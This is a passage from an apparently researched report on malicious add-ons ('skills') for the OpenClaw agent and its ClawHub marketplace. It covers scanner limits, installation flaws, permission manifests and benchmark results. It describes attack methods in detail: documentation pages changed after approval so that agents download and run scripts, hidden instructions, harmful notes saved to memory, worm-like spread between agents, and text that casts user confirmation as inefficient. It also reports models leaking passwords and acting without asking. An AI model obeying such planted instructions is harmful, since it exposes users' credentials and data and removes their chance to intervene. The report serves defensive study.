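Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring evidence in *Beyond Maliciousness*. They ran their own scanner on 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, then read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that it had classified as benign. They found no missed threats, which puts the likely miss rate below about 2.1%. However, the result is for a different scanner, and 2.1% of a registry the size of ClawHub would still be more than a thousand skills.

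Pandey and colleagues also rescanned 89 skills and got the same verdict 84% of the time. Most of the changes were among borderline cases, so an honest publisher whose skill is near the threshold may pass or fail partly by luck.

### Content that changes after approval

A scan examines only the skill's files, but those files can direct the agent to a web page whose owner can edit it at any time. The security company AIR demonstrated this in June 2026. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the demonstration to "The Story of Skills", a report that AIR's Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo published on 22 June.

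AIR built a skill for designing landing pages with Stitch, a Google tool. It got the skill accepted into a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars and advertised it on Instagram. The skill referred the agent to a website AIR controlled for setup documentation, and the website at first led to the real Stitch documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe.

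Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to include instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address. AIR didn't have to edit the skill, so scanners had no new version of it to examine.

Hoppe read the skill file, which was still public in September, and found no malicious code. The file contained instructions for the agent to consult the latest documentation, install what was missing and avoid bothering the user with technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool. Only the address given for the documentation was wrong, and most users wouldn't know where Google keeps it.

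AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has confirmed the number, and AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills. The method is better established. AIR tested scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by the skills.sh directory, not ClawHub's full pipeline, but The Hacker News reports that the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector and others three weeks earlier. Trail of Bits concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep changing the package until it passes.

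Daily rescanning can catch malicious files that antivirus engines previously passed, but it doesn't solve this problem because the files stay the same and only the linked page changes. A registry could fetch linked pages regularly, but a page's owner could change it between visits or show the scanner different content. ClawHub could also ban skills that take instructions from outside sources, but that would affect many legitimate ones. AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that drew instructions from unverified sources, with 6.7 million installations between them, according to SiliconANGLE.

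Dependencies can change after approval too. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,871 of the skills they studied declared a dependency, and 2,830 of these did not fix the version of at least one. The agent may then install a release published after the scan. In 75 cases, a dependency was hosted somewhere an outsider might be able to take over.

A registry scan does not check changes made to a skill's content after the scan finishes, but limits enforced while the skill runs can still help. A later section describes those limits.

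### Two faults at installation

Registry checks also give little protection if the software on the user's machine ignores a failed check or loads code that never went through the registry, and OpenClaw has had both problems.

The first was CVE-2026-41377, which allowed a plug-in to be installed even when the security scan failed. Engineers call this failing open. VulnCheck, the security company that wrote the public record of the flaw, rated it medium severity, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation as of 29 April. ClawHub's current rule, which stops publication after repeated scan failures or timeouts, is safer.

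The second fault concerned plug-ins in the agent's workspace. A user can acquire one without installing anything, for example by downloading a stranger's software project that includes it. OSV's *CVE-2026-62222* (2026) describes how OpenClaw could load untrusted workspace plug-ins while looking for plug-ins during setup, and rates the severity as high (7.1 out of 10). OpenClaw fixed the fault in version 2026.5.22, and the public record followed on 17 July.

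OpenClaw had already dealt with two similar faults that spring. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026) describes the simpler one, in which running OpenClaw from a downloaded project's folder was enough to execute any plug-in inside it. After the March fix, versions before 2026.4.10 could still choose a workspace plug-in over OpenClaw's own when setting up a messaging channel, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-43571* (2026).

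Each of these three separate faults let OpenClaw run code from a folder before the user had decided to trust it. Even a perfect scanner on ClawHub would not have stopped any of them, because the plug-ins didn't have to come from ClawHub.

### Human review

A person can notice things that scanners miss, such as a documentation link to the wrong company or a bookkeeping address with no obvious owner, but reviewing every skill by hand would take a lot of reading. At ten minutes per review, which is optimistic for a skill with scripts, ClawHub's growth in spring would have required about 58 hours of reading every day. That would occupy more than seven full-time reviewers with no days off, and it doesn't include updates. OpenClaw reports that it scans thousands of publishing events a day, and every thousand would add 167 hours.

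Reviewing only the most popular skills would take much less time. Xiong and Zhang found that the most-downloaded tenth of listings received 46.93% of all downloads. At ten minutes each, reading those approximately 6,500 skills once would take about 1,100 hours, or about 27 working weeks for one person. But attackers would then have a reason to keep their skills just below the cut-off, and reviewers would have to reread a popular skill whenever it changed.

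Xiong and Zhang suggest that, once someone has tested how accurate the evidence of privileged access is, reviewers start with the skills that show it. This seems a better use of limited time than waiting for complaints. ClawHub still depends partly on users to report bad listings, and according to OpenClaw's *CLI*, as of July, reporting a package notified moderators but didn't automatically hide it.

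### Signing and trusted publishing

A digital signature lets a user's computer check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. Koc and colleagues include signing in their diagram of the ClawScan pipeline, but only as a proposal.

Signing would have helped with a fault that OpenClaw disclosed in April. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42428* (2026), OpenClaw could install plug-in archives from ClawHub without checking them against the registry's integrity records. OpenClaw now runs a digest check, which covers most of that problem. A signature would add protection if someone broke into ClawHub and replaced both a file and its digest.

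Neither method helps against a malicious author, who can sign malware as easily as anything else. Signing also requires honest authors to keep their keys safe and replace any that are lost or stolen.

ClawHub offers trusted publishing for packages such as native plug-ins. The publisher links a package to one GitHub repository and one automated workflow, and ClawHub checks that each release came from there. The publisher then doesn't have to store a long-lasting access token that someone could steal. This reduces the risk of a compromise like the one that affected Axios but doesn't remove it, because publishers can still fall back on ordinary token-based publishing and an attacker might take over the repository instead. As of July, trusted publishing was not available for standalone skills.

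### Version pinning

Pinning keeps an add-on at the version the user has examined. If the invoice sorter's author sells it to a criminal, a user who has pinned it won't get the criminal's update. ClawHub's command-line tool skips pinned skills when it updates everything else, and it won't overwrite one even if the user tries to force the installation.

The main drawback of pinning is that the user also misses security fixes until they review a new version and unpin the skill. Pinning keeps the skill's own files unchanged, but not the web pages they link to or any dependencies without a fixed version, so it would have given no protection against what AIR demonstrated.

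### Publisher identity

ClawHub makes it hard to publish a plug-in under someone else's name. If a package name starts with @openclaw, only someone with access to that account can publish it. ClawHub also rejects topic labels such as "official" and "verified", and it doesn't treat new organisations as trusted by default. These rules are little burden for honest publishers and help against simple impersonation.

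Requirements for opening an account are a much weaker defence. According to an error message quoted in a community guide on ClawHub, a GitHub account must be at least 14 days old, up from a week in February. An attacker can open accounts two weeks in advance. Checking legal identity would make it harder for a banned publisher to return, but it would also exclude people with good reasons to publish under a pseudonym, and someone would have to pay for the checks.

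Even a verified identity proves only who published an add-on. GitHub warns that its marketplace badge confirms facts about the publisher, such as ownership of a web domain, and that GitHub doesn't inspect third-party code. A known OpenClaw maintainer wrote the Roku skill with no apparent bad intent, but the skill still accepted commands without clear access control.

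## How an agent's trust in its add-ons enlarges the damage

A malicious add-on that gets past the registry can run harmful code directly on the machine, as ordinary malware would. It can also give instructions to an agent that already has access to the user's accounts, files and tools. Amplification is the harm an add-on does because an agent acts on it, beyond what the same code would do if a user ran it once.

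Suppose a malicious version of the invoice sorter contains a script that copies passwords from the freelancer's computer. If the freelancer ran the script by hand, the thief would get whatever passwords were on the machine at that moment. If the agent only runs the script, the thief gets the same passwords, so the agent hasn't amplified the damage. The agent does amplify it if the skill also gets it to search the freelancer's mailbox, repeat the theft every week, or save a note that affects later conversations. The agent can also reduce the damage, since it might refuse to run a script that the freelancer would have run. For a skill with no code, the fair comparison is with a person who carries out the same written steps once.

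### Trust in the add-on and trust in the agent

Misplaced trust enlarges the damage in two ways. The agent may follow a stranger's text in an add-on as if the operator had written it. Users may also take the agent's advice or approve its requests because it is their own assistant.

Accounts of ClawHavoc differ on whether the attackers exploited the user's trust or the agent's. In Infosecurity Magazine, McCarty says "The bad guy is asking the victim to do something" and compares the campaign to ClickFix, a scam in which a web page persuades visitors to fix an invented problem by pasting in a command. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes skills that instructed the agent to download and run the malware. Both accounts can be true of the same skill, because the user and the agent read the same page. An agent with shell access might run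 the command itself, while one without it might pass the instruction on to the user, as with the fake Yahoo Finance skill.

However, a user who reads a skill before installing it may still not know what the agent will read, because some skills hide instructions from the people checking them (VirusTotal, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, 2026).

### How often agents follow malicious skills

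The most detailed test of the agent's trust is in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, which Niu, Qu and colleagues published in June 2026. Their benchmark, SafeClawArena, has 406 tasks, 100 of which involve malicious skills. They ran it on OpenClaw and two related frameworks, NemoClaw and SeClaw. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's system for running OpenClaw, and it puts the Gateway and the agent's tools under separate user accounts. SeClaw is a variant with more security checks and fewer features.

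For each task, the researchers' software started a fresh copy of the framework in a container, planted fake credentials and added the malicious skill. A simulated user then made a reasonable request. An automatic checker looked for the fake credentials in nine kinds of output, including replies, outgoing messages, memory files and logs. In the 100 skill tasks, an attack counted as successful if the agent followed the hidden instruction or the malicious code ran.

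| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 73% | 73% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 76% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 61% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 64% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 47% | 18% |

Only 60 of the 100 tasks rely on written instructions, so these rates don't show how often the models obeyed harmful text. Those instructions might present collecting credentials as part of setting up a project, tell the agent to save a harmful preference, or state that somebody has already approved access to secrets. Another 20 tasks use a native plug-in that comes with the skill, and the last 20 use a script that the user asks the agent to run.

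The plug-in attacks always succeeded on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was in use, because the code ran in the Gateway without going through the model. They always failed on SeClaw, which can't load plug-ins from skills. Without the 20 plug-in tasks, the average attack success rate was 60% on OpenClaw and 31% on SeClaw. SeClaw is still clearly safer, but part of its advantage in the full results comes from leaving out a feature that some users want.

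For two of the models on NemoClaw, the published figures can be split into written instructions and scripts. GPT-5.4 followed the harmful instructions in 48 of 60 tasks (80%), and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 11 (18%). But Opus ran 16 of the 20 scripts, while GPT-5.4 ran 8. Niu and colleagues explain that the skills looked legitimate and that Opus was more willing to run a helper the user had explicitly asked for. A model that is good at spotting suspicious text may therefore still run suspicious code. On OpenClaw, the published averages show only that the five models together followed between roughly 47% and 70% of the written instructions.

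One of Opus's refusals is a good example of how an agent should respond. The instructions in a skill for managing backups included a false claim that the agent had been authorised to display passwords by a security audit, which never took place. Opus told the user that it would not follow the skill's suspicious instructions and described them as an attempt to trick an AI into leaking sensitive data. GPT-5.1-Codex and Gemini 3 Flash both complied with the same skill.

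### Guidance loaded at start-up

A skill can also influence an agent without giving it orders. *Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines skills that use a hook to add text to the agent's context at start-up, before the user has made any request. Many legitimate skills do this to give the agent better working habits. The researchers found 134 popular ones on ClawHub, and the highest-rated had 221,000 downloads.

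A malicious skill can use the same hook to describe a harmful action as good practice. For example, the text might present a software project's version history as clutter that engineers routinely remove. Nothing happens until the user makes a vague request, such as to free up disk space. The agent then has to decide what counts as clutter, and it deletes the history.

The researchers wrote 26 malicious skills and tested them on OpenClaw with its default settings, in a fictional developer's simulated home directory. They tried each skill with six models and two ordinary requests, for 312 runs. They report success rates from 16.0% to 64.2%, and in most cases the agent carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation. DeepSeek V3.2 was the most vulnerable model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted well.

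Success meant different things for different skills, so the higher figure doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of the attacks caused damage. Ten skills succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action, but eight succeeded if it merely gave unsafe advice, and another eight if it inserted advertising or similar content into a reply.

The study's baseline is also weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues ran the requests without any malicious skill, but only on DeepSeek-V3. They recorded no harmful behaviour in three of six categories, and values of 0.12 for disruption, 0.22 for leaked data and 0.5 for persistence (lasting changes to the system). If these are proportions, half the persistence requests led to harmful behaviour even without the attack. The researchers call the baseline clean and attribute these cases to legitimate administrative advice. The larger increases in other categories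 are more convincing evidence that the start-up text changed the agent's behaviour.

### Many accounts in one place

Connecting more accounts to an agent makes it more useful, but a malicious skill can exploit all of them. Niu and colleagues point out that the agent uses the same credentials no matter what prompted an action. When it sends an email, the mail service can't distinguish a user's request from an instruction in a skill or document. The invoice sorter needs only one mailbox, but a malicious version could also direct the agent to the freelancer's cloud storage and team chat.

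In one case in *Trojan's Whisper*, the user asked for help moving to a new computer. A malicious skill had redefined a safe backup as one that includes credentials, so the agent found login keys, the credentials for three cloud services and the passwords from the user's projects, each stored in a different place, and collected them in a single archive.

SafeClawArena has 146 tasks in which credentials might leak from one place to another. In one type, the user asks the agent to summarise a project's settings in an online document and email the link to colleagues. The agent reads a settings file that contains passwords and copies them into the document. The attack success rate on OpenClaw ranged from 8.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.8% with GPT-5.4. Many of these tasks involve no malicious add-on, so the results measure how readily agents move secrets between services rather than how often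 malicious skills cause this.

### Action with nobody present

OpenClaw runs continuously and can start work from a schedule or an incoming message, so a harmful step can happen repeatedly and without a person at the keyboard. A script that the freelancer runs once can steal only existing invoices, while a weekly job can also steal each new one.

In some of the 146 tasks above, Niu and colleagues had the agent act on a scheduled job or an automatic message from another service. In some of these, the message asks for a routine-sounding report on the system's settings, and the report contains passwords. Others get the agent to schedule the same report for later, so the leak continues after the conversation ends.

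The malicious text in *Trojan's Whisper* also encouraged agents to act without asking the user, typically by describing confirmation requests as inefficient. This could leave even a user at the computer with no chance to intervene. However, the user's absence probably adds less harm than it seems to, because a user who is present may also let dangerous commands through. Anthropic's testers, for example, let through most of the ones they were shown.

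### Instructions that stay in memory

OpenClaw keeps the agent's memory and standing instructions in text files and loads them into later conversations. If a skill gets the agent to save a harmful instruction in those files, uninstalling the skill doesn't remove the instruction.

In one group of SafeClawArena tasks, a skill contains an instruction to remember a preference for showing settings in full. When the user asks the agent to verify the current settings in a later conversation, the agent follows the saved preference and displays the database password. The agent cannot easily recognise that the preference came from an attacker, because it looks like anything else the agent has saved to memory.

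Another 60 tasks test broader tampering with memory and configuration. In some, the researchers restarted the Gateway between conversations to confirm that the harmful note survived. The attack success rate on OpenClaw ranged from 10% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 78% with GPT-5.1-Codex. SeClaw audits its memory and can restore earlier versions, but these defenses lowered the success rate of the attacks they were meant to stop by only about one percentage point compared with OpenClaw.

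*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu et al., October 2026) tested the two halves of such an attack separately. In the first half, the attacker uses a web page, email or file to try to get the agent to save malicious text or install a malicious skill. The test of the second half started with the malicious text or skill already in place and measured whether the agent acted on it during an ordinary task. On OpenClaw, the first half succeeded in 65.7% of cases and the second in 69.2%, averaged over four models.

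SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality and limits, was the easiest file to corrupt. Corrupting AGENTS.md, which contains the agent's standing instructions, was the most dangerous, and led to harmful action in 77.8% of OpenClaw cases, averaged over three of the models. In almost every framework, getting an agent to install a malicious skill was harder than changing a text file, because the agent had to find the package, sometimes download it, and put it in the right folder.

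These averages are probably too high for a typical attack because Li and colleagues kept only automatically generated cases that had already worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only 20.1% of the cases generated for the first half of the benchmark and 46.1% of those for the second met that standard. The benchmark therefore measures how well attacks that worked on one model carry over to others.

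Some newer systems can also turn memory into skills, writing or revising them automatically from records of past tasks. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) tested one such system, SkillClaw, with an attacker supplying 10% of the records. The attacker's chosen behaviour ended up in a lasting skill in 546 of 600 trials. This result covers only what the system wrote into its skills, and an agent might still decline to follow them.

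After removing a suspicious skill, an operator should also check the agent's memory, standing instructions and scheduled jobs. Restoring these files from a copy made before the skill was installed is safer than searching for the harmful sentence, which may look ordinary.

### Spread to other agents

A malicious skill can affect agents that never loaded it if they share files or conversations with one that did. Under OpenClaw's default session access, a skill installed for the freelancer's invoice agent could get that agent to send instructions to the family agent, which might treat them as part of its normal work.

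SafeClawArena tests a simpler form of spread. In ten tasks, one agent reviews a project's settings and saves the results, including passwords, to shared memory. A second agent starts later and loads that memory, including passwords it doesn't need. SeClaw keeps the contexts of different tasks and channels apart, which lowered attack success by an average of 14 percentage points across these tasks and a similar group in which secrets carry over within one long conversation.

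Li and colleagues also describe ClawWorm, an earlier experiment in which an attacker's messages got OpenClaw agents to add malicious instructions to their own AGENTS.md files. If such an agent then sent similar messages to other agents, the attack could spread without further work from the attacker.

There is much less evidence that attacks spread between agents than that they persist through memory. Suwansathit and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could spread an attack across a whole network of agents by passing harmful text to its peers. But only one of the 470 security advisories they studied concerned communication between agents, which they attribute to the novelty of such systems. Most people may also run only one agent, leaving no other agent on their Gateway for an attack to reach.

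### Users who follow the agent's advice

An agent may be unable to do some of what an attacker wants, such as entering the computer's administrator password or approving a bank transfer. The user can do both, and a malicious skill can make the agent advise the user to do so. Wang and colleagues list the exploitation of people's trust in agents among the threats to OpenClaw. Users have good reasons for this trust, since they chose the assistant and it has probably been right many times. The advice is also in the agent's usual style, with no indication that a stranger's skill prompted it.

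Eight of the skills in *Trojan's Whisper* worked by changing the agent's advice. When a user asked for help with a faulty trading program, the agent gave full instructions for intercepting the program's encrypted traffic, a method the skill had described as a standard way to find errors. The agent warned that this might expose secret keys but still presented the method as reasonable. Attacks meant to get the agent to recommend malicious software packages were the most successful in the study, and nearly always worked on every model except Claude.

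The researchers counted these attacks as successful once the agent had given the advice. Neither they nor Niu and colleagues used human participants, so their results don't show how many people would have followed it. To measure how much the agent's voice adds, a study would have to give the same instruction to some people on a web page and to others through their own agent. Attackers evidently thought the method worked, since they used it in more than 300 ClawHavoc skills, but without a count of victims, this doesn't show the size of the effect.

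### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models resist prompt injection considerably better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases and against Opus 5 in 2.0%. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on two later models, reports a further improvement.

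Two tests from November 2026 found higher success rates for attackers. *Conartist* (2026), which included OpenClaw, used another model to improve each attack over up to three attempts. The attacks succeeded in 21.35% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 17.19% against Claude Haiku 5.5. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to carry out social engineering attacks on personal agents. These succeeded in 11.7% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 14.3% against Kimi K3 and 34.8% against GLM 5.3 Flash.

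None of these results comes from tests of malicious skills, and there is good reason to doubt that the improvement fully carries over to them. A model can learn to ignore instructions in a web page it is summarising because it rarely has any reason to follow them, but learning to ignore the instructions in skills would make the skills useless.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence of this gap. On two older prompt injection benchmarks, attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time. Attacks that used outside content to try to corrupt OpenClaw's lasting files and skills succeeded against the same models in 64.7% and 62.0% of cases. The newer attacks are harder in several ways and went through the selection described above, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But a model can resist nearly all attacks on an ordinary injection test and still have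 serious weaknesses elsewhere.

Model rankings also change from one test to another. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall attack rate on OpenClaw in SafeClawArena, at 69.7%, but the lowest of the four models Li and colleagues tested with malicious text already in place, at 44.7%. An operator can't assume that the safest model in one test will be the safest with a particular skill.

Models generally do better against crude attacks than disguised ones. In *SkillJect* (2026), openly malicious skill instructions failed on every model tested in OpenClaw, but disguised ones still worked. Stronger models will probably catch more of the disguised ones, but none of the malicious-skill experiments above used a model as recent as Claude Opus 5, so the size of that improvement is unknown.

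### What ordinary malware can do without an agent

Ordinary malware can already do much of the same damage, which is the strongest reason to doubt that an agent's trust in its add-ons adds much to it. The stealer that ClawHavoc delivered could steal data whether or not the victim had an agent. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026), the Windows malware could also capture the credentials the agent used. It did not need to manipulate the agent to get them.

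Malware can also run on a schedule and survive the removal of the skill that delivered it, as Unit 42 found with some early auto-updater skills. It can write directly to the agent's memory file, which ten SafeClawArena tasks simulate. So once malicious code is running outside a sandbox under the user's account, the agent's obedience adds little to the damage. This applies to most native plug-ins and to any script with full access. If someone installed a ClawHavoc "helper", the agent may have contributed mainly by recommending it.

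An agent's trust in its add-ons matters more when the attacker has only text. A skill with no code can still direct an agent that has access to a mailbox. That trust also matters when the operator has blocked shell commands but left the agent connected to email and cloud storage, because a password stealer can't run there but a written instruction to forward certain messages might still work. Because an agent can interpret what it reads, an attacker could also ask for the most sensitive contracts without knowing their file names, which a simple stealer can't do.

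The agent may also reduce the harm. A malicious program runs whenever a user starts it, but in 49 of 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw didn't carry out the harmful written instructions. Anthropic's human testers refused far less often. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a careful model could well protect some users better than they would protect themselves. It can do so only if it sees the harmful part. It doesn't see that part in a native plug-in, and it may not in a script that it runs without reading.

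### Damage without an attacker

Some of the same features can cause harm even when everyone involved is honest. In 20 SafeClawArena tasks, the user asks for help with a problem, such as a faulty connection, and tells the agent to save the main findings to memory. The agent saves passwords along with the findings, then displays the passwords weeks later when the user asks for a reminder. OpenClaw's logs can also expose credentials. The version tested masked them on the screen but recorded them in full in the log file, so a later request to explain the log could reveal them.

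A badly written skill could make this occasional mistake routine. If the invoice sorter included an instruction to remember "all connection details", every user who installed it might end up with a mailbox password in the agent's memory.

Well-documented cases of a badly written add-on leading an agent to destroy data are harder to find. The mass deletion of Summer Yue's email resulted from a lost instruction and involved no add-on. OpenClaw's example of agentic risk, a skill that directs the agent to a tool that can wipe a live system, shows how an honest author could cause the same kind of loss. The author knows which option is dangerous and assumes the reader does too, but the agent may choose it while trying to finish the task.

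## Permission declarations and least privilege for add-ons

Least privilege limits what a skill can do without anyone first having to work out whether it is malicious. An agent can't carry out a dangerous instruction without the access it requires, whether the instruction's author was careless or malicious. Phones apply a version of this rule by having developers declare which sensitive resources an app needs and denying it the rest. OpenClaw's plug-in manifest describes a plug-in but doesn't restrict its code, and most skills declare no permissions. Researchers proposed several remedies in 2026 and tested some of them on working agents.

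### What a manifest has to state

A permission manifest is useful only if a program can check a request against it. For files, it has to name folders and distinguish reading from changing or deleting. For commands, it has to name particular programs or scripts, because an add-on with general permission to run Python can use a script to open files and contact servers, which gets around most other limits. For network access, it has to list specific addresses, since "internet access" covers an attacker's server as well as the mail provider's. It also has to state which credentials the add-on may use and for what, and when the permission ends.

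A manifest for the invoice sorter might look like this. The format is invented for illustration.

```yaml
add-on: invoice-sorter, version 1.4.0
files:
  read: Invoices/
  create or change: Invoices/
  delete: nothing
commands: the bundled text-extraction script only
network: mail.example.com
credentials: mailbox, read-only
duration: until the current task ends
```

Suppose the skill tells the agent to save a supplier's invoice in Invoices/Acme/March. The host (the software that runs the agent, such as OpenClaw's Gateway) finds that folder in the manifest and permits the action. The skill then tells the agent to email a copy to a bookkeeping address. The manifest grants only read access to the mailbox, so the host blocks the email. If the freelancer does have a bookkeeper, they can add permission to send to that one address, and they can check that it's the right one much more reliably than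 a scanner can.

The host has to enforce the manifest outside the model, because the model could ignore a manifest that appears only in its prompt. When the model follows a skill's written instructions, the host can check each tool call before carrying it out. Code in a native plug-in or script can make requests without tool calls, so a sandbox or the operating system has to enforce its limits.

Someone other than the add-on's author also has to approve the manifest. A malicious author would include the bookkeeping address, and the freelancer would then have to notice it.

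### Why "allowed-tools" doesn't restrict a skill

The common skill format has a field, "allowed-tools", that looks like a permission list. An author can use it in the metadata at the top of SKILL.md to list tools, such as file reading or shell commands that start with a certain program. The Agent Skills specification describes the listed tools as "pre-approved to run" and the field as experimental, with support that may vary between agents. Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and quoted this field as an example.

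Pre-approving a tool does not forbid the others. Pandey and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code runs the listed tools without asking and leaves every other tool available. If the invoice sorter listed only file reading, the agent could still run commands, subject to the usual prompts, though a user might conclude otherwise. If the author also listed the shell, those prompts would disappear. An author can therefore reduce the checks by listing more tools, but doesn't lose access to any tool by leaving it off the list.

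The field also cannot declare access to credentials or to environment variables, settings that often contain passwords and keys. Pandey and colleagues found four separate proposals in the format's repository for fields that would declare such access.

### What skill files suggest and what happens when skills run

Pandey and colleagues also measured how much access skills can use and how well their authors declare it. Their October 2026 study covers 6,309 listings, 2,362 from ClawHub and 3,947 from another marketplace, skillsmp. They left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that almost nobody uses.

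First, a language model read every file in each skill and listed the capabilities it found evidence for. Then an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, which recorded the agent's processes, tool calls and network activity. Another model, usually Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, assessed the recordings. The runs included skills that had raised no suspicion, so that the researchers could measure their access too.

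| Capability | Listings whose files suggest it | Listings for which the sandbox recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Running shell commands | About 50% | 518 (8%) |
| Writing files | 31% | 2,571 (41%) |
| Using the network | 31% | 286 (5%) |
| Reading credentials | 13% | 344 (5%) |

The differences arise partly because a single run exercises only part of a skill. A skill that uploads a report on request won't contact the network if the test request is only to write the report. But the sandbox also recorded actions that the test agent would have taken without the skill, which probably explains why file writing was more common in the runs than in the files.

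The shell figure is especially doubtful. Most skills were tested without a control run, in which the agent works without the skill. Where there were control runs, all of them also involved shell commands and environment reads. The sandbox recorded each of those activities for exactly 518 listings, which is also the number of listings whose files a different model had read in the first stage. The 8% may therefore reflect how the researchers ran one batch rather than what the skills did.

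Reading a skill's files and running the skill revealed different risks. Of the 3,339 listings in which at least one method found a risk, 1,653 were flagged only by reading the files, 708 only by running the skill, and 978 by both. A marketplace that generated manifests using only one method would probably leave out access that the other would have found.

Authors' own declarations were rare. Of the 6,061 listings with readable metadata, 770 (12.7%) used "allowed-tools". Pandey and colleagues compared these declarations with the files for the five kinds of capability that both could express:

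- 457 (59%) left out at least one capability that the files suggested.
- 304 (39%) listed at least one that the files didn't suggest.
- 166 (22%) matched.

These add up to more than 770 because 157 declarations had both kinds of error. ClawHub authors used the field more often than skillsmp authors (17.7% against 9.9%), but 88% of their declarations left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

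The 59% is less worrying than it sounds, because listing a tool in this field removes its approval prompts. A careful author who wants the user to approve each shell command should therefore leave the shell out. The 304 declarations that list tools the skill doesn't need are more worrying, since they can switch off prompts for those tools.

The study's best argument for permissions is that powerful skills greatly outnumber malicious ones. The scanner rated each listing's exposure, meaning how much harm its access could do. It rated 1,621 listings high or critical but classified 1,306 of these as benign, so a search for malware would not flag them. Pandey and colleagues suggest that reviewers start with risky combinations, such as the 397 listings with access to both credentials and the network. Most of the researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outside group has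 checked its labels.

### SkillGuard and enforcement at each tool call

In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that enforces a manifest much like the one above. Each entry names a capability, such as reading a file or posting data to the web, and specifies whether to allow it, ask the user or deny it. An entry can also set conditions, such as limiting file access to the current project.

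SkillGuard loads the manifest along with the skill and combines it with the operator's default rules. Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the call into a capability and looks for an entry that covers it. If the entry requires approval, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse it. Session approval keeps the entry's original conditions, so approving one edit inside the project doesn't allow edits in other folders. In the tests, SkillGuard blocked anything the manifest didn't cover.

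Shell commands need an extra step because a single command can do almost anything. A second, read-only agent examines the command and any script it refers to, then lists the capabilities they require. SkillGuard checks these capabilities too, and blocks the command if the analysis fails. For example, a skill for editing Word documents might include a "backup" script that uploads the document to an attacker. Running the script requires permission to post to the web, which the manifest for a legitimate document editor wouldn't include.

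Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 cases from SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with malicious versions. Each case had an obvious attack and one disguised as a normal step. They used three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Claude Code. The arrows point from the result without SkillGuard to the result with it.

| Agent and model | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
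|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini Flash 2.5 | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |

With SkillGuard, successful attacks fell from 108 to 58 across the 300 runs. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 108 to 100 of 124, entirely because of Codex CLI. Pan and colleagues suggest that some manifests lacked permissions that Codex CLI needed for legitimate steps. SkillGuard also increased average token use by about 25% and nearly doubled Codex CLI's running time. Claude Code ran faster because it tended to stop after a refusal instead of trying another approach.

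Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill legitimately needed. In one, an email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to another address "for monitoring". The manifest already allowed sending email, so SkillGuard had no basis for blocking this. A list of permitted recipients might have helped there. In another case, a document skill told the agent to replace politically sensitive words, and such a list wouldn't have helped because editing the document was the skill's job.

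The test is also easier than the situation on ClawHub because the attacker had no control over the manifests. Pan's team wrote them using the safe version of each skill. This resembles an attack in which someone tampers with an honest author's skill but can't change its manifest. The ClawHavoc attackers published their own skills, so they would have written the manifests too.

On the other hand, the researchers automatically approved every request that the manifest covered, and a real user might refuse some. Such refusals would probably help only a little, since Anthropic's testers rarely refused dangerous commands.

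### SkillScope and limits that depend on the task

Even an honest manifest can be too broad if the user approves it once, at installation. Suppose a freelancer usually wants an invoice-sorting skill just to file invoices, but sometimes asks it to email the month's invoices to a bookkeeper. The manifest has to include permission to send email, or those occasional requests will fail. The skill can then also send email during every filing job.

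*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill that does more than the user asks. The skill records periods of concentrated work and charts them. When a user asks to see the last seven days, it also tells the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, along with details of the computer and its command history. Sending the chart would be fine if the user had asked to share it, but not when they only want to look at it.

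SkillScope therefore judges each sensitive action against a particular request. An action is over-privileged if the request doesn't authorise it, or if the agent could complete the task without it. The inputs are the skill's files and a set of user requests, which SkillScope generates itself:

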